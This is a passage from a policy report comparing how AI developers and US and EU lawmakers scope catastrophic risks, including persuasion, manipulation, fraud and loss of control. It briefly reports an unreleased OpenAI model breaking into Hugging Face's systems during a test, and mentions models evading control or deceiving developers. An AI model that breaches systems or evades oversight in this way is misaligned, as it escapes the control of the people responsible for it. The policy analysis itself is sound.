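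The campaign fails mainly because OpenAI's definition counts only physical harm and financial loss, and the loss of a fair election is neither. If OpenAI lowered the death threshold from thousands to 50, roughly the level in California's law, the campaign would still fail because it kills nobody. A lower financial threshold would help somewhat, since a disputed election might well cost a country a billion dollars, but the assessment would then depend on a side effect. If the definition included the loss of a fair election, there would be a good case that the campaign meets at least three of the criteria, and an arguable case that it meets those on measurability and remedy.

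OpenAI could then still have excluded persuasion as too hard to measure, but that reason would have put it among the research categories, alongside nuclear weapons. To leave it off both lists, the company had to believe either that mass persuasion could not even contribute to severe harm, which is hard to defend, or that it was not worth researching, but OpenAI did not say which.

### Critics and defenders of the removal

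*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) collected reactions the day after the change. Courtney Radsch, a fellow at several policy institutes, objected that OpenAI ignored context, because persuasion may be gravely dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people living under authoritarian governments. This criticism is fair because the limit is based on the number of victims, regardless of who they are.

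Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that fights AI-made fakes, called dropping persuasion as a risk category a mistake at a time when models were becoming more persuasive. He wondered whether OpenAI cared only about revenue, but gave no evidence about its motive. The same update weakened the commercial reason for dropping the category, because OpenAI would now release a model with high capability as long as it had sufficient safeguards. Keeping persuasion would have meant more tests and perhaps more safeguards, but it would not have automatically blocked a product.

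Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said it would be a troubling trend if companies gave a risk lower priority just as their systems were getting closer to posing it. Letting a developer rewrite its own criteria creates this danger even if the new criteria are sensible.

A safety researcher at another organisation, who spoke anonymously, thought it reasonable for OpenAI to deal with malicious persuasion through its terms of service. He considered it hard to test before release and more ambiguous than help with a chemical attack. Goldman and Kahn mention a study by researchers at Cornell and MIT in which conversations with a chatbot led people to question conspiracy theories. This supports his point about ambiguity, because few people would want a developer to remove a model's ability to persuade in this way.

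Two later critics were more concerned with the method than with persuasion itself. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, objected that the framework applies only to specific, named and measurable things that might go wrong. The criteria do make it difficult to include a poorly understood danger, although the research categories reduce this difficulty. Future of Being Human's 2026 paper *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* calls persuasion an "orphan risk". The paper concedes that OpenAI's other measures were real, but says they were discretionary. The company published no thresholds for them, committed to no response in advance and kept no public version history that would show when its approach changed. Without such a history, it is harder to hold a developer to its word. Outsiders noticed the removal of persuasion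 in April 2025 because the framework was a dated public document. They would find it much harder to notice if OpenAI moved two investigators from influence operations to fraud.

### What returned in 2026

OpenAI brought persuasion back as an assessed risk on 28 May 2026 in a new document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU Code. The document covers the four risks that the Code specifies, including harmful manipulation. In its announcement, OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach and the new document as serving specific regulatory obligations. The company therefore did not reverse its 2025 decision, and manipulation remains outside the Preparedness Framework.

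OpenAI defines the risk as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including influence operations and election interference. This clearly covers the twelve activists' campaign. OpenAI's examples are all campaigns aimed at the public, whereas the Code also names powerful decision makers, such as a central banker whom a model misleads in private. The new document mentions more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses only as risks that the definition includes, so manipulation doesn't have to reach either figure.

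For cyber offence, CBRN and loss of control, OpenAI sets out three tiers of capability with examples, and estimates how severe and how probable the harm is. It does neither for manipulation, the fourth risk. It calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and says that monitoring after release may suit manipulation risks better than testing a model beforehand.

The newness of the field only partly explains this. OpenAI also calls most of its tiers for loss of control exploratory, yet it published them. It had already published four grades for persuasion in 2023 and could have revised them.

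There is a serious argument that monitoring is the right method. The damage an influence campaign does depends on the number of accounts, the audience and what the other side is saying, none of which a tester can observe by questioning a model in a laboratory. A campaign also takes many requests over weeks or months, so the company's logs record it and its investigators have time to intervene. With a pathogen recipe, a single answer may be enough, and nobody can take it back. A limit on persuasive ability would also affect teachers and health campaigns as well as propagandists.

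The opposing argument is that monitoring should inform the decision whether to release a model, but comes too late to do so. OpenAI has not published a level of manipulation at which it would hold a model back. Its investigators see what people do on its own service, but much less of what happens after the text is posted on a social network. They also look for people who misuse the model, and banning accounts would not help if the model itself gradually steered millions of ordinary users towards some opinion.

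OpenAI lists the Code's relief for "similarly safe or safer" models among its reasons for not updating a report. That relief also seems hard to apply to manipulation, because the comparison relies on benchmark scores and OpenAI has described no benchmark for this risk.

The case for monitoring is convincing, but it doesn't show that testing is useless. OpenAI does both for cyber offence, and even a rough test of whether a new model shifts opinions more than the last one would help investigators judge how worried to be. The Code also requires measurable levels of capability for all four specified risks, so the missing tiers look like a gap in compliance. OpenAI may have a partial answer, since the public document is only a summary of the framework it maintains for the EU. But the company states in that summary that it currently estimates severity and probability for the other three risks,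 so a detailed unpublished assessment of manipulation is unlikely.

The return is more than a formality, because OpenAI must now publish a justification within 30 days of making a material change to the document, and EU officials can ask how it assesses the risk. Neither was true of the arrangements it made in 2025. *Orphan risks* finds little evidence that manipulation had become more probable in the intervening year, and attributes the change to regulators in California and the EU. This seems right, since OpenAI presents the document as a response to their rules.

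### Who is consulted and who decides

Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI draws on its own research and, "where appropriate", on academics, independent experts, the US government and industry bodies such as the Frontier Model Forum. The Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, and the chief executive or a designee decides. The company's leadership also appoints the group's members and may decide without them. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports, but only the board itself can reverse them.

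For the 2026 document, OpenAI adds the European Commission and other government agencies to the bodies it may hear from. Several senior people, including the head of Preparedness and the general counsel, can propose changes. The legal department oversees the process and decides which updates are required. Material changes go to the Safety and Security Committee and the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary for oversight.

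Lawyers are a natural choice for a compliance document, but they will tend to ask whether the law requires listing a risk, and it is not obvious who in that process would argue for including a risk that no law mentions. Election officials, who would know most about the activists' campaign, could take part only as "other stakeholders", whom OpenAI says it may consult.

### The rewriting of the safety rules in 2026

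Two events in 2026 gave OpenAI reason to reopen its Preparedness Framework. In July one of its unreleased models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and in August the company found that another model, Astra, might have reached the critical level for cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on 18 August the company announced a rewrite of the framework, most of which dated from 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI's own post that day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, described stronger monitoring, alignment and security, along with pauses in some training.

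The assessed categories stayed the same through mid-November. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, rated Astra critical for cybersecurity and linked to the April 2025 version of the framework. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report for its November models, has chapters on the same three tracked categories: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and self-improvement. The ratings thezvi quotes from it in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* cover only those three. A day after the system card, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explained the company's new safety cases and the reviews a model must pass before it moves from research to staff use and then to the public. These changes affect how thoroughly OpenAI checks a model, and at what stage.

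OpenAI's staffing follows the same three categories. In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had dissolved the Preparedness team, which was originally responsible for finding unknown risks. OpenAI denied this, and a spokesperson said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and self-improvement, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026). The spokesperson did not mention a leader for manipulation or for risks outside these three areas.

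OpenAI did change the Model Spec, one of the places to which it had moved persuasion. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that on 29 October the company reorganised the document around five values. One is human agency, which means that a model should help users make their own decisions. This value concerns how a model treats its user more than what that user does to millions of other people with the model's output. OpenAI added that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text.

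## The reasons twelve developers give for leaving risks out

OpenAI explained its removal of persuasion in one paragraph, which is more than most developers have written about any risk they leave out. Twenty companies promised at or after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024 to publish a safety framework, and twelve have done so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all twelve frameworks for SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management.

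### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

The researchers based 65 criteria on practices in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, then scored twelve companies on each, giving 780 scores. A score of 0% means that a company's framework does not mention the subject of the criterion, 25% that it covers it partly and with little detail, and 100% that there is almost no room for improvement. A company that writes "we may" scores lower than one that writes "we will". One researcher scored three of the study's four parts, and a second scored the part on governance. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency, and SaferAI published the reasoning behind each one.

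Risk identification is the part closest to scoping. The median there was 16%, and the companies ranged from 7% to 32%. Nine of the twelve monitor between two and four kinds of risk, usually drawn from CBRN, cyberattacks, manipulation and loss of control. Three of the scores bear directly on scope:

| Developer | Covers known risks | Explains exclusions | Looks for unknown kinds of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
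| OpenAI | 75% | 50% | 0% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 10% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| xAI | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Magic | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| G42 | 25% | 25% | 7% |
| NVIDIA | 25% | 10% | 7% |
| Meta | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Amazon | 25% | 0% | 10% |
| Microsoft | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Naver | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| Cohere | 10% | 10% | 0% |

A developer that covers many risks may still explain its exclusions poorly. Google DeepMind covers as much as OpenAI but says almost nothing about what it leaves out. Companies also gain little in this ranking by explaining their exclusions, because that criterion makes up only 5% of the total score.

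These scores are for documents, and a company may do more or less than it publishes. xAI released Grok 4 without the safety report it had promised in its framework. Anthropic described a method for finding unlisted dangers in 2022, but got no credit because the method is not in its framework. SaferAI also helped to write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company, which came third overall and is one of only three companies to score above 10% for explaining exclusions. Three of the study's six authors had helped to write the benchmark it uses.

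Some scores are debatable. Cohere gets 10% despite giving an explicit reason for two of its exclusions, while OpenAI gets 50% for publishing criteria that it does not apply to the risks it left out. The zeros are harder to dispute, because a zero means the document contains no explanation.

### The industry's case for a short list

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives the fullest defence of narrow frameworks. The Forum is an industry body whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It argues that developers already have general policies for most risks, and that a safety framework is an extra layer for the few dangers those policies may not handle. A framework can require a company to stop a release or even a training run, so it makes sense to reserve it for risks that might justify doing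 so.

The Forum lists four features that qualify a risk for inclusion: heightened marginal risk, severity and scale, credibility, and velocity and irreversibility. These closely match OpenAI's criteria, except that the Forum omits measurability. It considers economic damage large-scale if it reaches tens of billions of dollars, and it accepts a believable path to extreme harm even if that path is unlikely.

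Governments sort risks in a similar way. The UK's National Risk Register calls an event catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or costs tens of billions of pounds. The Forum adds that countries broadly agree about these extreme dangers, but that culture may shape how people see other AI risks.

According to the Forum, there is consensus that three areas pass this test: CBRN threats, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour. Every member's framework includes at least two of them. For example, Amazon asks whether a model gives "material uplift" to someone planning a CBRN or cyber attack, and Meta concentrates on cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons.

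This is a reasonable argument for treating some risks more strictly than others, but not for leaving the rest unmentioned. The four features are also general enough that two companies can apply them to the same risk and disagree. The reasons individual developers give are therefore worth testing one at a time.

### Immature science

Cohere, a Canadian developer that sells mainly to businesses, leaves out radiological and nuclear risks and the risk that models act autonomously or copy themselves. It argues that studies of the likelihood of these risks remain "limited in their methodological maturity" and often don't clearly explain how the harm would occur. Anthropic gave a similar reason for leaving persuasion out of the May 2025 version of its policy. According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compared five of the frameworks with the EU Code, Anthropic consulted experts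 and concluded that the capability was "not yet sufficiently understood" to include.

Both companies are right that the science is young, but it is also young for risks that developers include. The Frontier Model Forum describes autonomous behaviour as entirely novel and lacking established assessment methods, yet counts it among the three consensus areas. Google DeepMind includes the risk that a model pursues aims of its own, but labels its thresholds for that risk "exploratory" and sets no rule for how much of it is acceptable. So a company can include a poorly understood risk without overstating what it knows about it.

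Publishing early and improving later is also how the industry defends its frameworks in general. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, compares them to a minimum viable product, a rough first version that a company releases to learn from. On this view, critics should ask how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they list open questions and eventually resolve them, rather than dwell on thin justifications. If thin evidence can justify a commitment on biological weapons, it is hard to see why it rules out even a provisional commitment on persuasion.

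Cohere could partly defend leaving out autonomy, since its models are not among the most capable and the danger from their acting autonomously may well be remote. But that defense would apply only to its own products and would need checking with each new model. Cohere already grades the likelihood and severity of other harms from low to very high, so it could have given autonomy a tentative grade. Its reason also fits nuclear weapons badly, because their effects are well known and the uncertainty is about how much a chatbot would help someone to get one.

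Anthropic's "not yet" is the better version of this reason because it implies that the company will reconsider. Four months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework. The two companies had access to much the same research, so the state of the science cannot fully explain their different choices.

### Small or slow harms

A company that excludes a harm for being too small needs to state its threshold. OpenAI sets its financial threshold at hundreds of billions of dollars, about ten times the Forum's. Meta's list of catastrophic outcomes includes widespread economic damage from fraud and scams conducted at scale. Automated scams that cost households $30 billion would therefore be a catastrophe by the Forum's threshold, and probably by Meta's description, but not by OpenAI's threshold. Most companies give no figure and instead write "severe" or "unacceptable". Stelling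 and colleagues scored all twelve companies below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate.

Expert opinion gives some reason to doubt that only three or four kinds of risk are big enough to include. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 specialists using the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds and sees the group's answers between rounds. The panel judged that many AI risks could have catastrophic outcomes. These are opinions rather than measurements, but the Forum admits that developers also have limited evidence about how extreme harm would come about.

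Some risks are left out for reasons that have little to do with their size. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) that talk of existential risk makes present dangers a lower priority. Her example was military AI, which she said is already used to kill people. She was criticising the companies' public warnings, but her point also applies to their frameworks. The usual risk categories cover what terrorists, criminals or the model itself might do, but not what an army might do after buying access to a model.

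The argument about speed is more persuasive. If a harm builds up over years, a developer has time to notice it and respond, so it does not need to set thresholds in advance. But this only works if someone is watching for the harm, and Meta was the only one of the twelve that committed to scanning for new kinds of risk after release. A company that excludes dependence on chatbots because it develops slowly, and then does not look for it among its users, loses the time to respond that made the exclusion reasonable.

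### Risks to which the model adds nothing

Withholding a model protects nobody from a poisoner who can get the same help from a search engine. Meta applies this reasoning in its framework by acting only when a model would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from an Oxford research centre, calls this focus on added risk sensible in general.

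The choice of baseline matters, however. GovAI reports that some companies now compare their models with those of competitors, and may weaken their safeguards if a rival has released a similar model with weaker ones. Suppose three developers each sell a model that can imitate a relative's voice on the telephone. Each compares its model with the other two and finds no added risk. All three are correct, but none has assessed the rise in fraud that the three models cause together. A comparison with a world without such models would have revealed it.

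The Forum acknowledges this danger, which it calls "risk creep", but points out that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful company while careless ones carry on. That is a fair worry about safeguards, because they cost money and drive away customers, but it is a weaker reason to narrow the scope of an assessment. A developer can't know that its model "adds nothing new" until somebody has measured what it adds, so that claim is a poor reason for not starting an assessment.

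### Other policies, or no reason

Google DeepMind describes its framework as a complement to Google's existing practices on responsibility and safety. Large companies have such practices, and SaferAI's researchers did not score them, so some risks missing from the frameworks may get proper attention elsewhere. But such a general reference gives a reader little to check. To find out whether anyone at Google measures discrimination by its models, an outsider would need the name of the policy, what it requires, and who decides when the results are bad.

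Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Magic and Naver scored 0% for explaining their exclusions. Amazon's framework has nearly three pages on protecting its models from theft, down to the encryption standards, but doesn't explain why it leaves out manipulation, so lack of space is probably not the reason. NVIDIA scored only 10%, although it has a formula that rates risks by multiplying likelihood, severity and observability. An outsider could use the formula to work out why one risk on NVIDIA's list ranks above another, but not why a risk is missing from the list.

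### How Meta and Google DeepMind look for new risks

Meta first defines the catastrophes it wants to prevent, then maps the chains of events that could produce them, and then describes threat scenarios and the abilities a model would need to carry them out. In one scenario, a model breaks into a well-defended company network from start to finish without human help. To do this, the model would need to solve complex hacking exercises as well as a professional. This approach produces concrete tests, and Meta scored 41% for modelling how its risks could turn into harm, the highest of the twelve developers.

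The method's weakness is that it can only find paths to outcomes already on the list. Meta's remedy is to hold workshops where outside experts suggest new catastrophic outcomes or scenarios, and to design new assessments if they find any. Meta's score of 0% for finding unknown risks therefore looks too harsh. That criterion mainly concerns open-ended red teaming, in which testers probe a model for dangers that nobody has listed, and Meta got 63% on a separate criterion for monitoring new risks after release. Still, what the workshops find depends on who is invited, and virologists and network engineers are unlikely to suggest emotional dependence.

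Expert workshops can identify dangers that no current model poses, which testing would miss, but they can also miss behaviour that open-ended testing might find. The Forum also mentions studying how people use a model after release. This would probably have revealed the dependence that the invented company in the first section left out, because the company's own logs would have contained the evidence. The EU Code makes open-ended testing part of model evaluation, but the stated purpose of that testing is to improve understanding of a systemic risk, and the developer has already chosen its list of risks by then.

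Google DeepMind promises to "continue to assess" whether severe risks may arise in other areas. It added manipulation in September 2025, which is some evidence that it means this, and which made it the only company of the twelve to cover all four areas that SaferAI looked for. But the framework attributes the choice of areas to "early research" and describes no formal method. Outsiders can't tell what persuaded the company to add manipulation, so they can't predict what evidence would persuade it to add another area.

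### Four filters

Andrew Maynard, a risk researcher who publishes Future of Being Human, thinks these choices follow a pattern. In *Orphan risks*, he compares documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026, and identifies four filters that determine which risks tend to survive in companies' own frameworks. A risk is more likely to survive if staff can test for it (measurability), if the harm is extreme (severity), if someone can verify how the company handled it (auditability), and if including it does not put the company at a disadvantage against its rivals (competitive cost).

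Maynard uses the term "safety differential" for the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and those regulators select for it. This gap became easier to see after SaferAI's assessment, because companies began to keep separate voluntary and regulatory documents. Anthropic published a separate compliance framework in December 2025, and OpenAI did so in May 2026. Anthropic also replaced its voluntary policy in February 2026, dropping its promise to pause unilaterally and explaining the change at length. The clearest widening of scope in 2026 came in documents written for regulators. Maynard finds that companies write fluently about harmful manipulation where the law requires disclosure, but that most of their voluntary frameworks still omit it.

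Fable 5, an AI model made by Anthropic, wrote the first version of the paper under Maynard's direction in July 2026. In *Publish or Perish*, Maynard says that he rewrote the prose but left the model's ideas and analysis largely intact. According to the model's own account, reproduced in *Just how good is Anthropic's Fable at researching and writing*, it also checked the citations against primary sources. Maynard checked claims and citations too, but an Anthropic product did much of the work of comparing Anthropic with its competitors.

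The filters explain OpenAI's treatment of persuasion well, since persuasion is hard to measure and does not kill anyone directly. They explain the treatment of loss of control less well. Many developers include some form of it, probably because the possible harm is so extreme, even though it is at least as hard to measure and audit as persuasion and safeguards against it could be expensive. This suggests that a risk does not have to pass every filter, and that very high severity can make up for low scores on the others. Treating the filters as weights makes the theory more realistic but harder to refute, because someone who can adjust four weights can explain almost any list of risks after the fact.

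Google DeepMind's decision to include manipulation in its framework is harder to explain, because that risk should have failed at least two of the filters. One explanation is the way the company describes severity. OpenAI counts deaths and financial losses, while Google DeepMind refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining it. SaferAI marked Google DeepMind down for this vagueness, but the vague wording left room for manipulation where OpenAI's precise wording did not. A company that defines harm more precisely is easier to hold to account, but may lose some risks from its list as a result.

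The same revision that lengthened Google DeepMind's list of risks also loosened the commitments that come with listing one. The company can now justify releasing a model on the grounds that it adds little to the risk from competitors' models. It also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" and removed numbers from some of its thresholds. These changes are roughly what we would expect if developers leave out risks when including them would put them at a competitive disadvantage.

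The decision may not have been entirely voluntary either. The EU Code, which Google signed, made harmful manipulation a compulsory risk in July 2025, two months before the new version appeared. The timing doesn't prove that the Code was the cause, since Google DeepMind may have been working on manipulation for longer. But if it was, the case is no exception to Maynard's theory, because regulators would have chosen the risk and the company would only have added it to its framework.

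## Risks defined by US lawmakers and officials

US lawmakers, like those in the EU, have begun to decide which risks developers must assess. California and New York define these risks in public statutes, while the federal government left the choice to security officials, who keep their criteria secret, and later to the companies.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. The assessments only have to cover "catastrophic risk", so the definition of that term sets their minimum scope.

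### What counts as a catastrophic risk in California

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, contains a definition with five elements:

1. The risk is "foreseeable and material".
2. The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would "materially contribute" to the harm.
3. The harm reaches a minimum size: over 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or property losses and damage above $1 billion.
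4. The harm arises from a single incident.
5. In that incident, the model does at least one of three things. It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It acts without meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Or it evades the control of its developer or user.

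The second element is broad. The model doesn't have to be the main cause of the harm, and the words "development" and "storage" cover harm that happens before release or after someone steals the model. The thresholds for harm are also much lower than those in OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

The law excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form outside a foundation model (a general-purpose model trained on broad data), and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. It also excludes harm caused by a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in the value of shares does not count as a loss of property.

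The exception for public information uses a better baseline than some companies do, because a developer can cite a textbook or a search engine but not a rival's chatbot. The exception for the federal government is more worrying, because it writes into the statute what companies mostly leave unstated, that they exclude what an army might lawfully do with a model.

### Three harms put through the definition

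Suppose extortionists use an AI agent to attack a firm that runs the record systems of 40 hospitals. Over one weekend, the agent breaks in and encrypts the records. Ambulances drive further, and 60 patients die or are seriously injured because they are treated too late. The harm is large enough, it arises from one incident, and the model contributed materially to it, even though the immediate cause was delayed treatment.

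Whether the attack counts depends on how closely the extortionists supervised the agent. If they named a target and left it to work, the attack probably qualifies. If a skilled hacker used the model to write the malicious code but directed each step, the attack falls outside the definition because a human meaningfully supervised the model, even if the same 60 casualties result. It would be a stretch to say that the model was "evading" its developer's control because the hacker had bypassed its safeguards. The weapons clause has no condition about supervision, so it covers a human who misuses the model. The EU Code's definition of cyber offence also covers attacks that people direct.

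This gap may not matter much in practice. A test of hacking skill gives about the same result whether a person or the model directs the attack, so a developer that tests for autonomous attacks will also learn a good deal about assisted ones.

The gap is more serious for fraud. If criminals used models to imitate relatives and bank staff on the telephone, and committed 25,000 frauds in a year with an average loss of $44,000, the total loss would be $1.1 billion. Theft by false pretense is on the list of crimes, and money should count as property, which includes intangible property. But each fraud would be a separate incident, and the average loss is less than one twenty-thousandth of the threshold. The law doesn't define "incident", so if one unsupervised agent made all 25,000 calls, someone could argue that they were a single incident. That argument wouldn't be available if thousands of unconnected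 criminals each made a few calls, although the public would lose just as much.

Mass manipulation of voters is the clearest exclusion. The twelve activists' campaign to swing an election kills nobody and destroys no property. Changing the casualty and damage thresholds would not bring it into scope, because persuading voters is not on the list of conduct. Even a riot over the disputed result that seriously injured 200 people would be excluded, because the model would not have helped with a weapon, committed a listed crime or escaped anyone's control. OpenAI's compliance document does cover manipulation, but it does so because of the EU Code.

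### How California arrived at its list

The legislature worked in public, so its reasoning is easier to follow than a company's. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, begins its "Scoping" passage with the advice of an expert group that Governor Gavin Newsom had convened. The group recommended that policymakers focus on marginal risk, meaning the risk added beyond that of older technologies such as search engines. The committee then argued that each kind of conduct on the list would once have required expert-level knowledge. For example, a search engine might direct someone to information about deadly pathogens, but a frontier model could guide that person through making a new one.

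This is a decent argument for including weapons and cyberattacks, but a weaker explanation of what the law leaves out. Earlier in the same analysis, the committee described chatbots that can be more persuasive than humans and a secret experiment in which bots posed as real people on Reddit to change users' minds. It warned that such exploitation, at scale, could undermine democratic institutions. A small group could not hold millions of tailored conversations before these models existed, so the marginal-risk test arguably supports including manipulation. In its passage on scoping, the committee gave no reason for omitting it.

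The committee lists the exceptions for public information, lost share value and federal activity among the changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns". The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill, and three other business associations opposed it unless amended. Anthropic supported it, as did labour, civil-society and AI safety groups. The last amendments appeared in print only the week before the hearing, and the committee noted that some advocates may not have had time to update their positions. Outsiders can see which exceptions were added late and who was objecting at the time, which they cannot do for the EU Code's drafts.

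### Who can change the definition

Only the legislature can change SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but legislators removed that power. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology will instead review the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" each year and recommend updates, after hearing from academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies. These definitions determine which companies the law covers. The law does not require anyone to review which harms it covers.

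Newsom had stressed the need to adapt when he vetoed SB 53's stricter predecessor, SB 1047, in 2024. That bill would have created a board that could update which models the law covered. SB 53 provides only for advice on such updates.

Incident reports are unlikely to reveal the omission either. Developers and members of the public can report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, any death or injury from loss of control of a model or unauthorised access to its weights, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. It does not cover a rise in fraud or a manipulated election, so even full reporting could leave the office uninformed about the two largest gaps in the definition.

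New York's law now uses almost the same wording as California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026. The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), the original concerned "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage. The amended law adopts California's term "catastrophic risk" and its threshold of more than 50 people.

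The amendment to New York's law lowered the number of casualties required, which brings somewhat smaller disasters into scope, but it also specified that the harm must come from a single incident. A series of small frauds over a year is therefore less likely to count than before. Legislators also removed a ban on deploying models that create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and a requirement for annual independent audits. But they added reporting duties, and large developers must now publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new model.

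New York has a better route for correcting the list. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a new office in the Department of Financial Services must report every year from 2028 and may recommend changes to any part of the law, including the definition of catastrophic risk. The office can also make rules to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency. Its rules presumably couldn't change the statutory definition, but it might be able to collect information showing that the definition is too narrow.

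### A federal test with secret criteria

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Participation is voluntary, and the order does not authorise the government to require a licence.

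The order uses hacking ability to determine whether a model qualifies. A model that could guide a novice through making a pathogen but was only mediocre at hacking would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as part of a shift from AI safety towards AI security. It warns of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if officials draw the criteria narrowly, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

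Officials finished the framework around the start of August. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, described it as a test of hacking capabilities. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing people briefed on the framework, reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and "national security risks", but doesn't clearly define either phrase. The risks might include biological weapons or only cyberattacks. The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, so the review would miss much of the period when only a company's own staff use them.

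The order makes the benchmarking process classified, and *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (Axios, 2026) reports that the threshold is classified too. The framework is unclassified, but the White House withheld it from the public. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". On 4 August, staff went through the framework with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, found it unclear whether national security was the reason for keeping it from everyone else.

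There is a reasonable security argument for secrecy, though the White House has not made it publicly. A Semafor columnist suggests that the framework's real use is to give the government a head start in learning what new models can do, and that this knowledge could help in both cyberattack and defence and is worth keeping private. Publishing the tests could also show hostile governments which abilities US agencies consider most dangerous, and could let a developer train a model to score just below a known threshold.

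These arguments justify hiding the tests, but they are much weaker reasons for hiding the list of topics, because knowing that the government tests for attacks on power grids doesn't teach anyone how to attack one. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some technical detail should stay classified and proposes publishing the categories of capability that trigger a review. She points out that export-control rules worked this way for decades. The government published the encryption key length at which a product needed review and kept its assessment methods secret.

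Without such a list, outsiders can't argue that something is missing. A biological weapons specialist who suspects the review ignores pathogens doesn't know whether to object, because officials may already be testing for them. Members of Congress have the same problem. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) argued that policymakers need full access to the framework while they draft their own rules.

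CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive", but the public cannot tell which dangers the reviewers looked for. Administration officials had also told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the main federal testing unit, to pause its public reports on models, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

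Official discretion has the advantage of speed. If a new kind of attack appears, the NSA's director can change the threshold in the same month, whereas California would need a new bill. But the director could also drop a test just as quickly without anyone outside knowing.

### The White House accord

The federal government's next step gave companies more of the work. On 29 September 2026, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. No court can enforce the one-page accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Amazon's founder and Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign.

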